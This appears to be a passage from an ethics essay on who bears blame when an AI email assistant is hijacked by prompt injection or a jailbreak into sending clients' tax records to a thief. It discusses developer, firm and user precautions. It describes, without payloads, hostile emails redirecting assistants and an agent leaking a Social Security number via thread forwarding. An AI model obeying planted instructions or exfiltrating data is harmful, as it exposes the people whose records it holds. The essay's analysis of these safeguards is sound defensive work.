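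The employee in variant A is in the decorator's position only if the firm had made it their job to check incoming mail. Someone in that position can't use another person's deliberate wrong as an excuse, but is still responsible only if they failed to do their job. If the decorator had locked the door and a burglar had picked the lock, the decorator would have done what he was supposed to do.

### The outsider and the innocent agent

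Even if we accept the doctrine in full, it does not relieve the outsider. The outsider might argue that they only sent an email, and that the employee and the assistant did the rest. But the employee did not know about the hostile instructions, and the assistant, on Porter and colleagues' view, cannot choose not to act as it does. Nobody after the outsider acted both freely and with knowledge of the theft, so the outsider's position is like that of Peter with his drone.

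Criminal law reaches the same result when the person in the middle is human. In Kaiserman's example, D hands P a gun and says it contains only blanks, knowing that the bullets are real. P shoots at V, meaning only to frighten her, and kills her. P has not committed murder, so D cannot be an accomplice to murder. To avoid letting D off, courts apply the innocent agent rule, which treats D as having killed V and P as merely the instrument.

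Kaiserman sees two problems with the rule. The first is that P is not altogether innocent, because P meant to frighten V. The second is that some crimes make no sense when committed through someone else. For example, D does not commit bigamy by encouraging a man to marry again when amnesia has made him forget he is married. Neither problem arises in the outsider's case, because the employee wanted only to work through the mail, and a person can steal records through someone else.

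Even if an advanced model has enough freedom to count as an agent, as some people may think, that would not reduce the outsider's blame in variant A. The assistant mistook the outsider's instructions for ones it should follow, so its act would not be informed. A jailbreak would be a harder case if a free model understood that the employee was stealing and helped anyway. But the employee would then be in Stringer's position and the model in Omar's, and if Blomberg is right, the employee would be no less to blame.

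### Does being manipulated excuse the others?

The firm could also argue that the outsider manipulated it. Kaiserman uses three cases to show when manipulation excuses the person manipulated. In the first, a runaway trolley is heading towards ten people, and B switches it to another track, where it kills V. In the second, A wants V dead and sends the trolley towards the ten people, knowing that B will switch it. Kaiserman thinks B is equally responsible for V's death in both cases (though perhaps deserving praise for saving the ten), because B acts for the same reason each time. In the third, A uses hypnosis to force B to switch the trolley. B is not responsible, even though B would have done the same thing without the hypnosis, because B's own reasons played no part.

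The hostile email affects the assistant much as hypnosis affects B, by replacing the instructions it would otherwise have followed. It does not affect any of the people in this way. The employee asked for help with the mail for an ordinary reason, and their excuse is that they did not know about the email. The firm and the developer made their decisions before the outsider acted. Manipulation could excuse the firm only if someone had interfered with its own decision, for example by posing as a security consultant and advising it to remove the confirmation step.

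Experiments suggest that most people see a similar difference between interfering with someone's mind and changing their circumstances. Murray and Lombrozo (2017), in *Effects of Manipulation on Attributions of Causation, Free Will, and Moral Responsibility*, ran seven experiments with 480 participants each, using the same six stories. In one story, a tourist drops a pill from a skyscraper into a businessman's coffee. The drug in it makes the businessman want to kill, and he jumps up and knocks a table into a man called Cedric, killing him. In another version, a pigeon accidentally drops a nut into the coffee, and the businessman jumps up to kill Cedric without having been drugged. Across the six stories, participants rated the responsibility of the person in the businessman's position at 3.52 on a scale from 1 to 7 when someone had manipulated them, and 5.74 when no one had.

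Further experiments tested which feature made the difference. When nobody had planned the death, the second person's rating did not depend significantly on whether the first cause was a human or an animal, whether the human acted on purpose, or whether the human foresaw the other's reaction. In the last experiment, the first person always planned the death. The second person's average rating was 3.63 when the first person bypassed the second's reasoning, as the drug does, and 5.42 when the first person only altered the surroundings.

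Deliberately changing someone's circumstances can still lower that person's blame somewhat. In *Manipulating morality*, Phillips and Shaw asked 78 people about a government that causes a food shortage and hungry workers who then raid a village and kill innocent people. On average, participants rated the workers' blame at 5.32 when the government caused the shortage by accident and 4.35 when it did so to provoke the raid. In both versions, the workers were equally hungry and knew nothing of any plan.

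A second study, with 334 people, suggests that participants had not moved blame from the workers to the government. The government planned a raid in both versions, but the workers attacked the intended village in one and a different village in the other. They received slightly less blame for attacking the intended village (3.89, compared with 4.27), while the government's rating was almost the same in both versions. Later studies with other stories found that manipulated people received less blame because participants thought the manipulator had made them do it. How badly the manipulator had behaved did not explain the drop.

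The drop is hard to justify. The workers had never heard of the plan, so it didn't give them a better reason to kill anyone or make it harder for them to refrain. People might be similarly lenient toward the developer in variant C, since the planter wanted a developer to collect the page. But the workers and the businessman killed on purpose, so these results may not extend to parties that were merely careless.

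### The researcher whose text a thief copies

The stranger who copies the researcher's text in variant D has no excuse, because they knew what it would do and sent it in order to steal. Using someone else's words is no defence, just as borrowing a crowbar is no defence for a burglar.

Under Hart and Honoré's doctrine, the stranger's choice would clear the researcher completely. Without the doctrine, the researcher needs a better defence. Having told the truth is not enough, since Stringer did that too. Not wanting the theft helps, but is not enough either. Kaiserman describes a trader who sells a gun to a man she knows wants it to kill V, though she does not particularly want V to die. English law would make her guilty of murder as an accomplice. Kaiserman thinks that verdict is wrong, but he does hold her partially responsible for the death. A researcher who sent the text to someone who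 had announced a plan to rob accountants would be in much the same position.

Kaiserman proposes a measure of how much each cause contributed to a harm. For the researcher's decision to publish, it is

P(leak, given publication) ÷ sum of P(leak, given each cause),

where the sum includes publication itself. Here is an example with invented numbers. Treat the developer's and the firm's decisions as background, so that the only causes are the publication and the stranger's decision to steal, and assume that the text works whenever someone sends it. If there is a 0.5 chance that a stranger will decide to steal, the probability of a leak given publication is 0.5. Now suppose that, before we know whether the researcher will publish, a stranger who has decided to steal has a 0.9 chance of finding a text that works, because such texts are common. The researcher's contribution is then 0.5 ÷ (0.5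 + 0.9), or about 36%. If such texts are rare and the chance is only 0.1, the researcher's contribution is 0.5 ÷ (0.5 + 0.1), or about 83%.

It seems right that publishing a rare attack contributes more than publishing a common one. But in the second case the researcher would have contributed far more than the thief, and nobody would think the researcher more to blame. The contributions always add up to 1, but they are shares of causation, not of blame. Kaiserman would agree, since contribution is only one of his three dimensions of responsibility.

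The researcher's best defence is therefore that they had a good enough reason to publish. They cannot rely on not knowing who the thief would be, because someone who shows a working attack to thousands of readers may be nearly certain that one of them will use it. They need to show that the warning did some good, and that a less dangerous version would not have done as much. Often a researcher can describe a weakness without giving the exact text, or tell the developer first and allow time for a repair. With prompt injection, though, the developer may never be able to repair the weakness completely, and firms need to know about the danger to limit what their assistants can do.

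The Cline case provides evidence on both sides. Cline acted only after Khan went public, but by then the attacker seems to have already found and used Khan's demonstration code. Reporting a weakness privately is therefore not enough to stop strangers from using an attack if they can already find a working version.

Publication also means that anyone who reads the warning can no longer plead ignorance. Before publication, the firm might have said it had no idea an email could do this. If it read the warning and left the assistant running unchanged, it would be like a decorator who goes out and leaves the door unlocked after a neighbour has told him there are burglars in the street.

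## What the developer knew, could have done and chose

The developer in the inbox case had an even clearer warning than that decorator. Before releasing the model, it attacked the model itself and saw some of the attacks succeed. The client could argue as follows:

1. The developer knew that hostile text can hijack models of this kind.
2. It could have lowered the risk by training the model further, adding filters, restricting how customers used it, or delaying the release.
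3. It released the model anyway.
4. The leak was the kind of harm it had foreseen.
5. So the developer is morally responsible for the leak, whoever else is too.

If the four premises are true, the leak is attributable to the developer in Porter and colleagues' sense. To blame the developer, the client must also show that the developer did not have a good enough reason to release the model when and how it did.

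### Knowing the kind of attack

Developers have largely conceded the first premise. ITPro's *Anthropic suspends Fable and Mythos systems "for all users"* reports that Anthropic suspended two of its models in June 2026 after the US government raised the danger of jailbreaks. Anthropic said that no developer can currently make a model perfectly resistant to jailbreaks. It also thought that someone would probably find universal jailbreaks eventually, and had stressed this when it first released Fable 5. Anthropic describes a universal jailbreak as one that gets detailed and accurate answers to most questions in a field that the safeguards are meant to block. Developers also have their own test results on prompt injection.

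Hilbert (2026), in *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows*, argues that a company can be liable if its deliberate decisions made a category of harmful output a foreseeable risk, even if nobody foresaw the particular output. On this view, the developer could be liable even if it knew nothing about the outsider's email and nobody had seen the email's wording before.

Every harm belongs to many categories, and whether a developer foresaw it depends on which category is used. Every harm would count as foreseen if the category were "something will go wrong with our software", since every software company expects that, and none would if it were as narrow as "an email with exactly these words".

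A sensible test is whether knowing about the category would have helped the developer choose a precaution. A developer that expects planted text to make assistants send out confidential files can train its model to resist such text, or recommend blocking the sending of files to unknown addresses. Expecting only that something will go wrong doesn't suggest any particular precaution.

Under this test, a new attack excuses the developer only if the precautions against known attacks would not have stopped it. Suppose the outsider had hidden the instructions in a voicemail recording. The block on unknown addresses would still have prevented the theft, so the attack's novelty would not excuse the developer. If the outsider had instead worked out the contents of the files from tiny differences in the assistant's response times, a method nobody had ever reported, the block would not have helped and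 the developer would have a good excuse.

Mukherjee and Chang (2026), in *Operational Agency*, describe another way foresight can fail. In their example, a user asks an AI system for a report on market trends, and the system creates further agents that copy copyrighted material on a large scale. The people involved can then say they neither intended nor foresaw the copying, because the system worked out the steps itself. This defence is weak in the inbox case, because the outsider told the assistant what to send and where, and the assistant followed those instructions.

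### What would have lowered the risk

Developers' accounts also support the second premise. According to *Building safeguards for Claude*, Anthropic tested a tool that lets Claude operate a computer before launching it, and found that the tool could help spammers. Anthropic responded by adding new ways to detect misuse, an option to disable the tool for suspicious accounts, and protections against prompt injection. The suspension of Fable and Mythos shows that a developer can also withdraw a model after release, at least when customers reach it through the developer's own service.

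Hilbert cites a child-safety test of how well models avoid emotional grooming and manipulation. Grok 4 scored 0%, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2 scored 90%, and OpenAI's next listed model, GPT-5.4, scored 77%. Hilbert concludes that such scores reflect business choices and not the limits of the technology. OpenAI's drop to 77% could have been an accident, and the test did not involve planted instructions. But success rates for prompt injection vary just as widely between models, and a developer whose model does far worse than its rivals' cannot claim that it could have done no better.

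Nobody knows how to fix prompt injection completely, which is the strongest objection to the second premise. But the premise is only that the developer could have lowered the risk, for example by restricting what the model can do. David C passes on a suggestion that a model reading someone's text should have no more privileges than that person has. Under that rule, the assistant could not open the client files while reading a stranger's email. The Record reports that the person who suggested this admitted it would "massively limit the capabilities of AI agents". That loss may be large and should be weighed, but the restriction is still possible. The firm decides which files to connect, but the developer can make the restricted version the default or decline to sell the model for handling mail.

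When a remedy would have prevented only some leaks, it is hard for any one victim to show that it would have helped them. Suppose 4% of attacks succeed, and another month of training would have halved that. Of 500 leaks, about 250 would not have happened, but the client can't show that theirs was one of them. The developer could tell any one victim that the extra training might not have helped them, although it could not truthfully say this of all 500 together. Each victim can still complain that the developer exposed them to twice the necessary risk. The developer can't give the same reply to a client who asks why it didn't supply a block on sending files to unknown addresses, because that block would have stopped this particular leak.

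### Five layers of intention

The third premise covers only the release, but the developer had made many decisions before that. Hilbert, who has given expert testimony in lawsuits over social media algorithms and AI, argues in an October 2026 *PNAS* paper that courts should trace such decisions when AI causes harm. Machine learning always starts with an objective function, the score that training is meant to improve, and someone has to choose it. Even in "unsupervised" learning, where nobody labels the data, a researcher decides what the system should optimise. Hilbert identifies five layers at which people's intentions shape what a system does.

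| Layer | Who decides | In the inbox case |
|---|---|---|
| 0. Objective function | Developer and its investors | Rewarding the model for following instructions |
| 1. Training and alignment | Developer | How much to train against planted instructions |
| 2. Deployment | Deployer | Connecting the assistant to mail and client files |
| 3. Use | User | Asking it to handle the inbox |
| 4. Duty of care afterwards | User and operator | Watching for leaks and acting on them |

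On this view, an AI system's output combines the intentions of everyone in the table, even if none of them wanted that output. Hilbert compares these people to a village raising a child. Parents don't intend a cycling accident, but they should know whether their child needs glasses before the child rides to school. The chain of intentions would break only if a system could replace its objectives with ones that did not come from any human, and no existing system can. Having one model train another only lengthens the chain.

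Hilbert then asks three questions about each layer. The first, attribution, is whether the conduct was the party's own and intentional, and under what description. The developer intentionally trained a model to follow instructions and put it on sale, but did not intentionally send anyone's tax records to a thief.

The second is causation, which for Hilbert includes foreseeability. If nobody designed the harm into the system, the question is whether that kind of harm was foreseeable and whether a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the risk. For a user, the question is whether their instructions dominated the result and whether they bypassed reasonable safeguards. Hilbert thinks that as jailbreaking and prompt injection become established skills, causal responsibility could shift towards "the user or intermediary". But the company remains liable if its safeguards were inadequate.

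A successful jailbreak does not prove that the developer's safeguards were inadequate, since some jailbreaks get past every safeguard in use. In variant B, where the employee writes the jailbreak, the case against the developer depends on what the employee had to do. A reasonable alternative design was clearly available if the employee copied a trick that had been public for months and that other developers had already blocked, but one may not have been available if the employee spent weeks discovering something new.

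Hilbert's account fits variant A less well because the table doesn't include the outsider. The person at layer 3 is the employee, who made an ordinary request, so shifting responsibility towards the user would put it on the wrong person. Variant C raises a similar problem at layer 1, where Hilbert calls training data a human selection, because the developer "selected" the planter's page only by collecting it along with millions of others.

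The third question is apportionment, or what proportional share each party bears. Hilbert needs shares because he is concerned with liability, but dividing blame this way would be the pie fallacy.

### Loaded dice, fair dice and rare outputs

How much responsibility each intention brings depends, for Hilbert, on how specific it was. A manufacturer who makes a die with only one side knows how it will land and intends that result. A manufacturer who makes a fair six-sided die chooses the probabilities but not any particular roll. Suppose that rolling the same number five times in a row would cause damage. The manufacturer did not intend this, but may have been reckless or negligent, depending on how foreseeable it was. A clear warning might be enough to shift responsibility to the person rolling. (Hilbert puts the chance at 0.01%, which is right for five sixes in five rolls. For five of any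 one number, the chance is 6 × (1/6)⁵, or about 0.08%.)

The developer chose the process that determines how likely the assistant is to produce different words, but not the particular words it produced. Hilbert says that this affects the degree of the developer's responsibility but does not remove it.

Choosing a distribution of outputs sometimes involves intending a rare one. A casino that buys a slot machine with a one-in-a-million jackpot intends the machine to pay it occasionally, because the jackpot attracts players. The casino doesn't know when the jackpot will come or who will win it, but the jackpot is part of its reason for choosing that machine. The leak is not part of the developer's reason for choosing its model, and the developer would be glad if no attack ever worked.

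Hilbert supports his argument with Elizabeth Anscombe's remark that it is nonsense to deny intending the means to one's chosen end. The remark does not support his argument here, because the leak was not a means to anything the developer wanted. The obedience that the outsider exploited was arguably a means, since an assistant that ignored instructions would be useless. But intending a model to follow instructions is not the same as intending it to follow a thief's, just as a hotel that tells its porters to carry guests' bags does not intend them to help a burglar dressed as a guest.

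The developer's responsibility for the leak must therefore rest on what it foresaw and how much care it took. Hilbert's grading allows for this, since he ranks knowledge, recklessness and negligence below purpose. But describing the output as a combination of intentions makes the developer sound more involved in the theft than it was.

A developer has to discover many of its model's weaknesses by testing it after training, unlike a dice manufacturer, which knows a die's probabilities from its shape. The best time to judge the developer is therefore at release, when it has the test results and can still change its mind.

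Ordinary players also roll at random, whereas an attacker is trying to get the bad result. Someone who wants five of the same number in a row can keep rolling until it happens, which takes 1,555 rolls on average, or less than an hour at one roll every two seconds. A warning to the person rolling does not help if that person wants the damage. In the inbox case, the warning would go to the firm or the employee, but the client would bear the loss.

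### "Someone else would have released it"

A developer may defend releasing a model by saying that a competitor would soon have released a similar one. *When AI Moves Downstream*, by Grodzinsky, Miller and Wolf, discusses a 2022 study in which David Widder and colleagues examined people who built open-source software for making deepfakes (realistic fake videos of real people). The participants thought their contributions hardly mattered, because others would have done the work or built something similar.

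A developer is not excused by the fact that its competitors would have done the same, just as a member of a firing squad is not excused by being sure that the others will shoot. If this excuse worked, five competing developers could each use it, and none of them would be responsible for anything their models did.

The claim may also be false, because a competitor would have released a different model with its own rate of successful attacks, and this outsider's email might not have worked on it.

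A better version of the defence is that the developer released a safer model so that customers would not buy a more dangerous one. This would justify the release if customers would otherwise have bought the dangerous model and the release did not push competitors to hurry. But only developers whose models are safer than the alternatives can use this defence.

Anthropic uses a comparison with what is already available for a different purpose, to rate the severity of jailbreaks. IT Brief New Zealand reports that the company's scale counts a jailbreak as severe only if it gives attackers something beyond what they can widely get already, or greatly reduces the skill, time or resources they need. Finding the software flaw Log4Shell before its disclosure would have been a major gain for an attacker, but finding it now would be no gain, because ordinary scanners detect it. This is a reasonable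 way to decide which jailbreaks to worry about most. It would not help the developer in the inbox case, because the assistant gave the outsider access to the client's tax records, which the outsider could not get elsewhere.

Competition can still make caution expensive. Hilbert cites developers' fear that if one of them pauses to improve safety, others will go ahead without strong protections. Almazora (2026) reports in *Anthropic IPO filing flags legal risks as Claude advisor offering expands* that Anthropic delayed training its next major model for more than a month while it improved its protections against theft of its technology. The company warned investors that similar pauses could delay revenue and let competitors pull ahead. So a developer can delay, and although part of what it loses is money, that is a poor reason to give the client for not delaying.

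### Benefits that justify a risk

A stronger defence for the developer is that the model's benefits justify its risk. The assistant saves accountants hours of work, and we accept some risk from cars and medicines for similar reasons. If the benefits are large enough and the developer has taken reasonable precautions, releasing a model that will occasionally leak files may be the right decision.

The developer has to compare the release with safer ways of releasing the same model, not only with never releasing it. Suppose 500 leaks cost clients £30,000 each, or £15 million in total, while the model saves its customers £100 million. Releasing it does more good than harm. Now suppose a £2 million filter would have prevented half the leaks without making the model less useful. By leaving it out, the developer saved itself £2 million and cost other people £7.5 million. The £100 million doesn't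 justify that choice, because customers would have saved the same amount with the filter in place.

Even this comparison leaves out who gains and who loses. The developer and the firm get most of the benefit, while the client loses their privacy and may never have agreed to the risk. Hilbert quotes the assumption that once a model is public, "the entire planet is red-teaming it for you for free", meaning that everyone is looking for its weaknesses. He replies that it isn't free, because someone suffers when a weakness causes harm, and that developers who learn this way should compensate victims quickly and adequately. A developer could accept this without admitting fault. If releasing the model was right because it benefits many people, those who profit from it have a reason to compensate the few it harms.

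### After the software leaves its maker

The question of whether developers are responsible for what others do with their software predates language models. In *On the Responsibility for Uses of Downstream Software*, Wolf, Miller and Grodzinsky (2019) distinguish two models. Under the Fixed History model, the software is taken as a given and its developers bear no responsibility for later uses. Under the Chained History model, they bear some. The paper proposes five features for deciding which model applies: how close the software is to the hardware, how risky it is, how sensitive its data is, how much its developers control or know about future users, and whether its purpose is general or special.

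They compare software close to the hardware with paint. A company that sells brushes and pigments deserves no blame if a customer paints a racist sign, and nobody holds an operating system's developers responsible for every program that runs on it. But if a spray paint proved particularly useful for large-scale graffiti and the manufacturer did nothing to discourage this use, the manufacturer might bear some responsibility. A supplier of nuclear materials also bears more responsibility than a supplier of timber, because its product is more dangerous.

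Grodzinsky and colleagues apply all the features to AI except closeness to the hardware. Risk, data and lack of control over users favour the Chained History model, while AI's general purpose favours the Fixed History model. They nevertheless treat large language models as a Chained History case and insist that developers must anticipate problems and reduce the risks before release. The features are not weighted, so a count of three to one does not settle much by itself. The spray paint example is more helpful because it shows how the maker of a general-purpose product stops being innocent. A developer whose tests show that its model is easy to hijack is like the manufacturer who has learned that its paint is used for graffiti.

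Some developers publish their models' weights, the numbers that training produced, so anyone can download a model and run it or retrain it to stop refusing requests. If the retrained model causes harm, the developer can argue that it released the model with safeguards. Hilbert agrees that when customers reach a model through the developer's service, removing its safeguards should reduce the developer's liability and increase the deployer's or user's.

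With published weights, though, the developer can often foresee that someone will strip out the safeguards, and it cannot withdraw the model afterwards. If it knew that anyone could remove a safeguard in an afternoon, it should have judged the release almost as if the safeguard weren't there. Removing a safeguard also matters only if that safeguard would have prevented the harm. If the accountancy firm had removed the model's refusals to write violent stories, that wouldn't help explain the theft of the tax records.

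Stack Overflow's *Ethical AI isn't just how you build it* (2022) describes how many open-source programmers say that they only provide a neutral tool, and appeal to licences that let people run the software for any purpose. Grodzinsky and colleagues reply that programmers have less control over users when they publish their code, and that this increases their responsibility. Control is normally a condition of responsibility, but these programmers chose to give it up. Similarly, a dog's owner has less control after letting it off the lead, and is more to blame if it bites someone.

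This does not show that publishing weights is wrong. Hilbert notes that open models can help people when closed ones refuse on safety grounds, and he thinks adequate warnings could shift responsibility from the developers of open models to those who deploy and use them. Grodzinsky and colleagues accept that when someone else misuses a programmer's open-source work, the programmer may sometimes have only "vicarious" responsibility, like a parent who is ashamed of what a grown-up child has done but is not to blame for it. They apply this only to people who took care to reduce the risks.

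### What developers say about their own responsibility

Developers publish usage policies that limit what customers may do with their models. Anthropic enforces its policy with automated systems and human reviewers. An employee who jailbreaks the firm's assistant may be breaking such a policy, but an outsider who sends a hostile email has never agreed to one. Enforcing a policy shows that the developer still has some control after release.

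The test results in system cards are good evidence for the first premise. Using them against the company that published them may seem unfair, and developers might respond by testing less. But a developer that avoided testing would have no better excuse, because it should have known what the tests would show.

Anthropic's *Voluntary commitments* describes thresholds at which the company must add particular safeguards. The thresholds cover chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, and the automation of research in fields such as AI development. Stealing one client's tax records is far below any of these, so a developer could fully meet such commitments and still be careless about the inbox.

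Anthropic also described risks to investors in the filing for its 2026 stock-market listing. Ortutay (2026), in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*, reports that 93 of the filing's 335 pages dealt with risks. Anthropic warned that its business could suffer if bad actors did damage with its models, or if its safeguards "fail to prevent such misuse". According to Almazora, it expected that it might face claims for negligence, defective products and failure to warn, including claims over how customers use its models. In an earlier version of the prospectus, Anthropic wrote that the autonomy of agents "could increase the potential for harm", as Reuters' *Anthropic Says Rogue AI Agents Pose Uncertain Legal Risk For Company* (2026) reports. It also doubted whether the limits on liability in its contracts would be "enforceable or adequate", according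 to Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Flags 'Significant & Unpredictable' Legal Risk From Autonomous AI Agents*.

The filing shows that Anthropic had considered this kind of harm in advance, which the first and fourth premises require. Anthropic also comes close to accepting a duty when it writes that leading AI companies "must invest in safety and alignment". The filing is not an admission of fault, because companies must tell investors what might go wrong, including lawsuits they would expect to win.

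For *Dislocated Accountabilities in the AI Supply Chain*, Widder and Nafus interviewed 27 AI engineers in companies, universities and open-source projects. Many did not think the questions in guidelines for responsible AI were theirs to answer, or that they had the power to act on them. Modern systems combine many ready-made parts handled by many people, and each engineer works on only a few of them. Any one engineer may be right that the problem is outside their job. But if a company's agency reduces to that of its members, as Porter and colleagues hold, a developer that has promised to invest in safety has to give someone the job of reading the test results and the authority to hold back the model.

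## The choices of the deployer and the user

Whatever the developer should have done before release, the accountancy firm chose to give the model access to its clients' files and its staff's email. The firm could limit the damage that a successful hostile email would do, though it could not retrain the model to resist such emails.

### What the assistant can reach and read

Suppose the firm has 400 clients and each hostile email has a 3% chance of working. If one works, the attacker can take everything the assistant can open. If the assistant can open every client's folder, each such email exposes 12 clients on average. If the firm's software opens only the folder of the client whose work the employee is doing, the average is 0.03. The attack is equally likely to succeed either way, so the choice affects only the size of the leak. A firm that connected all 400 folders because that was easier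 to set up is responsible for the size of the leak as well as for making one possible.

Disconnecting the folders would give limited protection, because mailboxes are full of confidential material too. For *Agents of Chaos*, twenty researchers spent two weeks probing AI agents that had email accounts and other tools. One agent refused a direct request for a Social Security number but disclosed it when asked to forward the whole email thread. A firm that relies on the model to recognise secrets has therefore chosen a weak safeguard. It would do better to remove a tool, for instance by letting the assistant draft messages but not send them.

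The firm also decides whose text the assistant acts on. It could follow the rule that a model reading a stranger's email should have no more privileges than the stranger, or it could make the assistant skip mail from anyone who isn't a client. The second option works only if the firm verifies senders, since anyone can put a client's name on an email. If the firm had done so and the thief had broken into a real client's account, the victim could still ask the firm for an explanation, but the firm would have a much better one than if it had let the assistant act on anyone's mail.

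### Approvals and logs

Setting up the confirmation step means choosing which actions need a person's approval. In *Acting with AI*, Yao (2026) proposes that an agent should describe an action and wait for approval if the action is irreversible, affects third parties, involves significant money or has legal consequences. Sending a client's tax records to an outside address clearly qualifies. Yao points out that coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex already ask permission for actions such as running commands and using the network, but these checks are based on technical risk. Sending an email is technically trivial, so an assistant with similar checks might send the records without asking.

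Some precautions don't need anyone's approval. The firm's mail software could refuse to send tax records to any address except the one the client registered. David C recommends concentrating on safeguards like this, which work the same way whatever the model does, rather than on trying to keep hostile text from reaching it. If such a rule is cheap and the firm instead asks the employee to approve every message, it has given a person a job that software would do more reliably, and it has less right to complain when that person makes a mistake.

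Keeping logs affects how long the harm from a leak lasts, though it doesn't stop the first leak. David C suggests recording enough to spot suspicious activity, possibly including everything the model reads and writes and every tool it uses. Attackers usually have to refine an attack before it works, so a series of failed attempts to use a tool may be an early warning. Suppose the leak happens on a Monday. A firm that reviews its logs daily can warn the client on Tuesday, before the thief applies for loans in the client's name. A firm without logs might find out three months later. The second firm would be partly responsible for the loans, even if both firms were equally careless about the leak.

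The party that controls the logs is often the one with most to lose from them. Yao therefore wants courts to treat missing or selective logs as evidence against whoever should have kept them. Something similar is true outside court. If the firm chose not to keep records, it can't expect the client to accept "we don't know what happened" as an excuse. (Logs also contain copies of confidential mail, so the firm has to protect them too.)

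### Who controls the risk

The firm controlled all these choices, which suggests that whoever controls a risk is responsible for it. The moral argument is that we can reasonably demand a precaution only from someone able to take it. Holding that person responsible also gives them a reason to act, but this practical argument suits liability better than blame, since a person can deserve blame even when blaming them would change nothing.

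*The risks of risk-based AI regulation* (Kretschmer, Kretschmer and colleagues, 2023) uses a similar idea to divide liability between developers and deployers. The division depends on whether a system needs continual updating after its release, and on whether the trouble comes from ordinary changes in the world or from people trying to game the system. The paper's example of a system that rarely needs updating is a camera that reads number plates at a parking garage. The developer should supply a new version if the country changes the design of its plates, but the garage operator is responsible if a driver gets in with a fake plate.

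A chat service built on a language model needs continual updating, and what its users type may feed back into it. For these services, Kretschmer and colleagues propose making the developer and deployer jointly liable for designing systems that minimise the risk from adversarial attacks. They also propose a joint duty to correct unlawful results quickly, which developers could not pass on to their customers by contract. The company closest to the user may lack both the knowledge and the technical means to fix the problem. On this view, a clause in the developer's terms that made the accountancy firm responsible for all security failures would not release the developer, because the firm would still be unable to retrain the model.

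The garage example does not fully fit the principle, because how often a system needs updating is a rough and sometimes wrong guide to who controls a risk. The operator can deal with fake plates by posting an attendant at the barrier. But if a driver finds that a small sticker makes the camera misread a genuine plate, only the developer can train the camera to ignore stickers. The scheme still makes the operator liable, because this too is an attack on a system that rarely needs updating.

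Asking who could have taken each precaution is a more accurate way to assign responsibility. The developer could have trained the model further. The firm could have given the system access to fewer folders, restricted where files could go and kept logs. The client can then complain to each party about the precautions it failed to take, and neither complaint weakens the other.

Control alone doesn't make someone responsible, though. A neighbour with your spare key could check every night that your door is locked, but isn't to blame for a burglary if they don't. The firm is different because it took on the job of protecting its clients' records and connected the assistant to them. It also can't avoid responsibility by giving control away. If it let every employee choose the assistant's permissions, without training or limits, it would be responsible for that choice too.

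### If the developer misled the firm

The firm might have been careful but relied on false information. Suppose the developer said that its model resists 99.9% of hostile emails, although it resisted only 70% in the developer's own tests, and that the firm receives 1,000 such emails a year. The firm would have expected one leak a year based on the developer's claim, but 300 if it had known the test results. The developer is to blame for the difference, and has wronged the firm as well as the clients.

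Even so, one leak a year is a lot for an accountancy firm, and the firm knowingly accepted that risk. The claim would fully excuse the firm only if the risk it implied was acceptable. A firm should multiply the claimed failure rate by the number of attacks it expects.

If the developer had promised that no attack could succeed, the firm's excuse would depend on whether it was reasonable to believe the promise. A bank with its own security department should have known better, since David C and others warn buyers about this promise, but three accountants in a small town might never have seen the warning. Yao describes a comparable rule in American law, under which a drug manufacturer can meet its duty to warn the patient by adequately warning the prescribing doctor. The rule depends on a professional who can understand the warning. Accountants are experts in tax, so a sentence on prompt injection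 deep in a technical document may not adequately warn an accountancy firm.

A developer's false claim about the model also excuses the firm only for decisions that relied on that claim. The firm needed logs and limits on access anyway, because employees can be dishonest and thieves can steal passwords, so the developer's lie does not excuse it if it had neither.

### Four employees

The person who gives the assistant its task usually controls much less than the firm does. How much blame they deserve depends on what they knew and what they could have done.

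The employee in variant A could not have known about the attack. They saw no sign of danger, and asking the assistant to do its normal job was not careless.

Now suppose the firm had told this employee, "Don't run the assistant on messages from unknown senders, because they can make it send out files," and the employee did it anyway to save time. The employee knew what kind of harm to expect and could easily have avoided it, so they share responsibility for the leak, even though they didn't want it. A less specific warning, such as a line at the bottom of the screen saying that AI can make mistakes, wouldn't have this effect, because the employee wouldn't know from it what to do differently. The firm is also responsible, since it could have blocked the assistant from reading those messages but chose to rely on a warning.

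Yao discusses a real case, *Mata v. Avianca*, in which lawyers filed a brief citing court decisions that ChatGPT had invented, and kept defending them after others questioned whether they existed. The lawyers could have looked the cases up in a legal database, and checking sources was part of their job, so their ignorance was a poor excuse. The accountancy employee has no comparable way to look inside the model, and can only avoid using it on risky mail.

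An employee who approves an action without reading it is harder to judge. If the assistant shows only "Send file? Yes/No", an employee who clicks "Yes" without reading is careless, but reading the message would not have helped, because it names neither the file nor the address. If the assistant instead shows "Send a client's 2025 tax records to an address that has never written to this firm?", reading the message takes five seconds and would have stopped the theft. If such messages are rare, the employee who clicks without looking is responsible for the leak, and may be more to blame than the one who ignored the general instruction about unknown senders, because the danger was specific and immediate.

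The employee in variant B wrote the jailbreak to steal the records. They knew what they were doing, could have stopped at any time and wanted the result, so they are to blame in a way that the other three are not. But the firm's choice of permissions also matters. It let the assistant open records that the employee had no right to see, and relied only on the model's refusals to protect them. Had the firm given the assistant only the employee's own permissions, the jailbreak might still have made the model request the file, but the file system would have denied the request.

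### Approval prompts and the moral crumple zone

Madeleine Clare Elish, who studies how people work with automated systems, coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame when such a system fails, and so protects the organisations that built and ran it. The term refers to the front of a car, which crumples in a crash to protect the people inside. Porter and colleagues explain why the person blamed is so often the nearest human operator. The operator's failure to step in is the easiest part of the causal chain to see, and the operator's job was often to be the last safeguard. The operator may also be the easiest person to sue.

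In the Uber case, only the safety driver faced criminal liability. Porter and colleagues write that a clinician who follows an AI system's wrong advice may also carry all the liability, even where the surrounding culture encouraged deference to the system. One study they cite recommends that, until the law on defective products changes, hospitals should use only AI tools that present information without recommending a treatment.

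Approval prompts can put an office worker in the same position. Suppose the assistant asks for approval 200 times a day, or 44,000 times over 220 working days, and perhaps one of those requests is hostile. Spending 15 seconds on each request would take 50 minutes a day, and the employee would find nothing wrong for months. Most people would start clicking "Yes" automatically. If the employee approves the hostile request this way, the firm will have a record of who approved it and when.

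Kretschmer and colleagues raise related doubts about the EU's reliance on human oversight of AI. People cannot check every output of a large system, and a sample is likely to miss rare failures. Overseers may react too slowly to prevent the harm, and there is evidence that people are poor at judging whether an algorithm is working as intended. Yao, who wants more approval prompts, accepts that users may get used to them and that researchers still need to test whether the prompts work.

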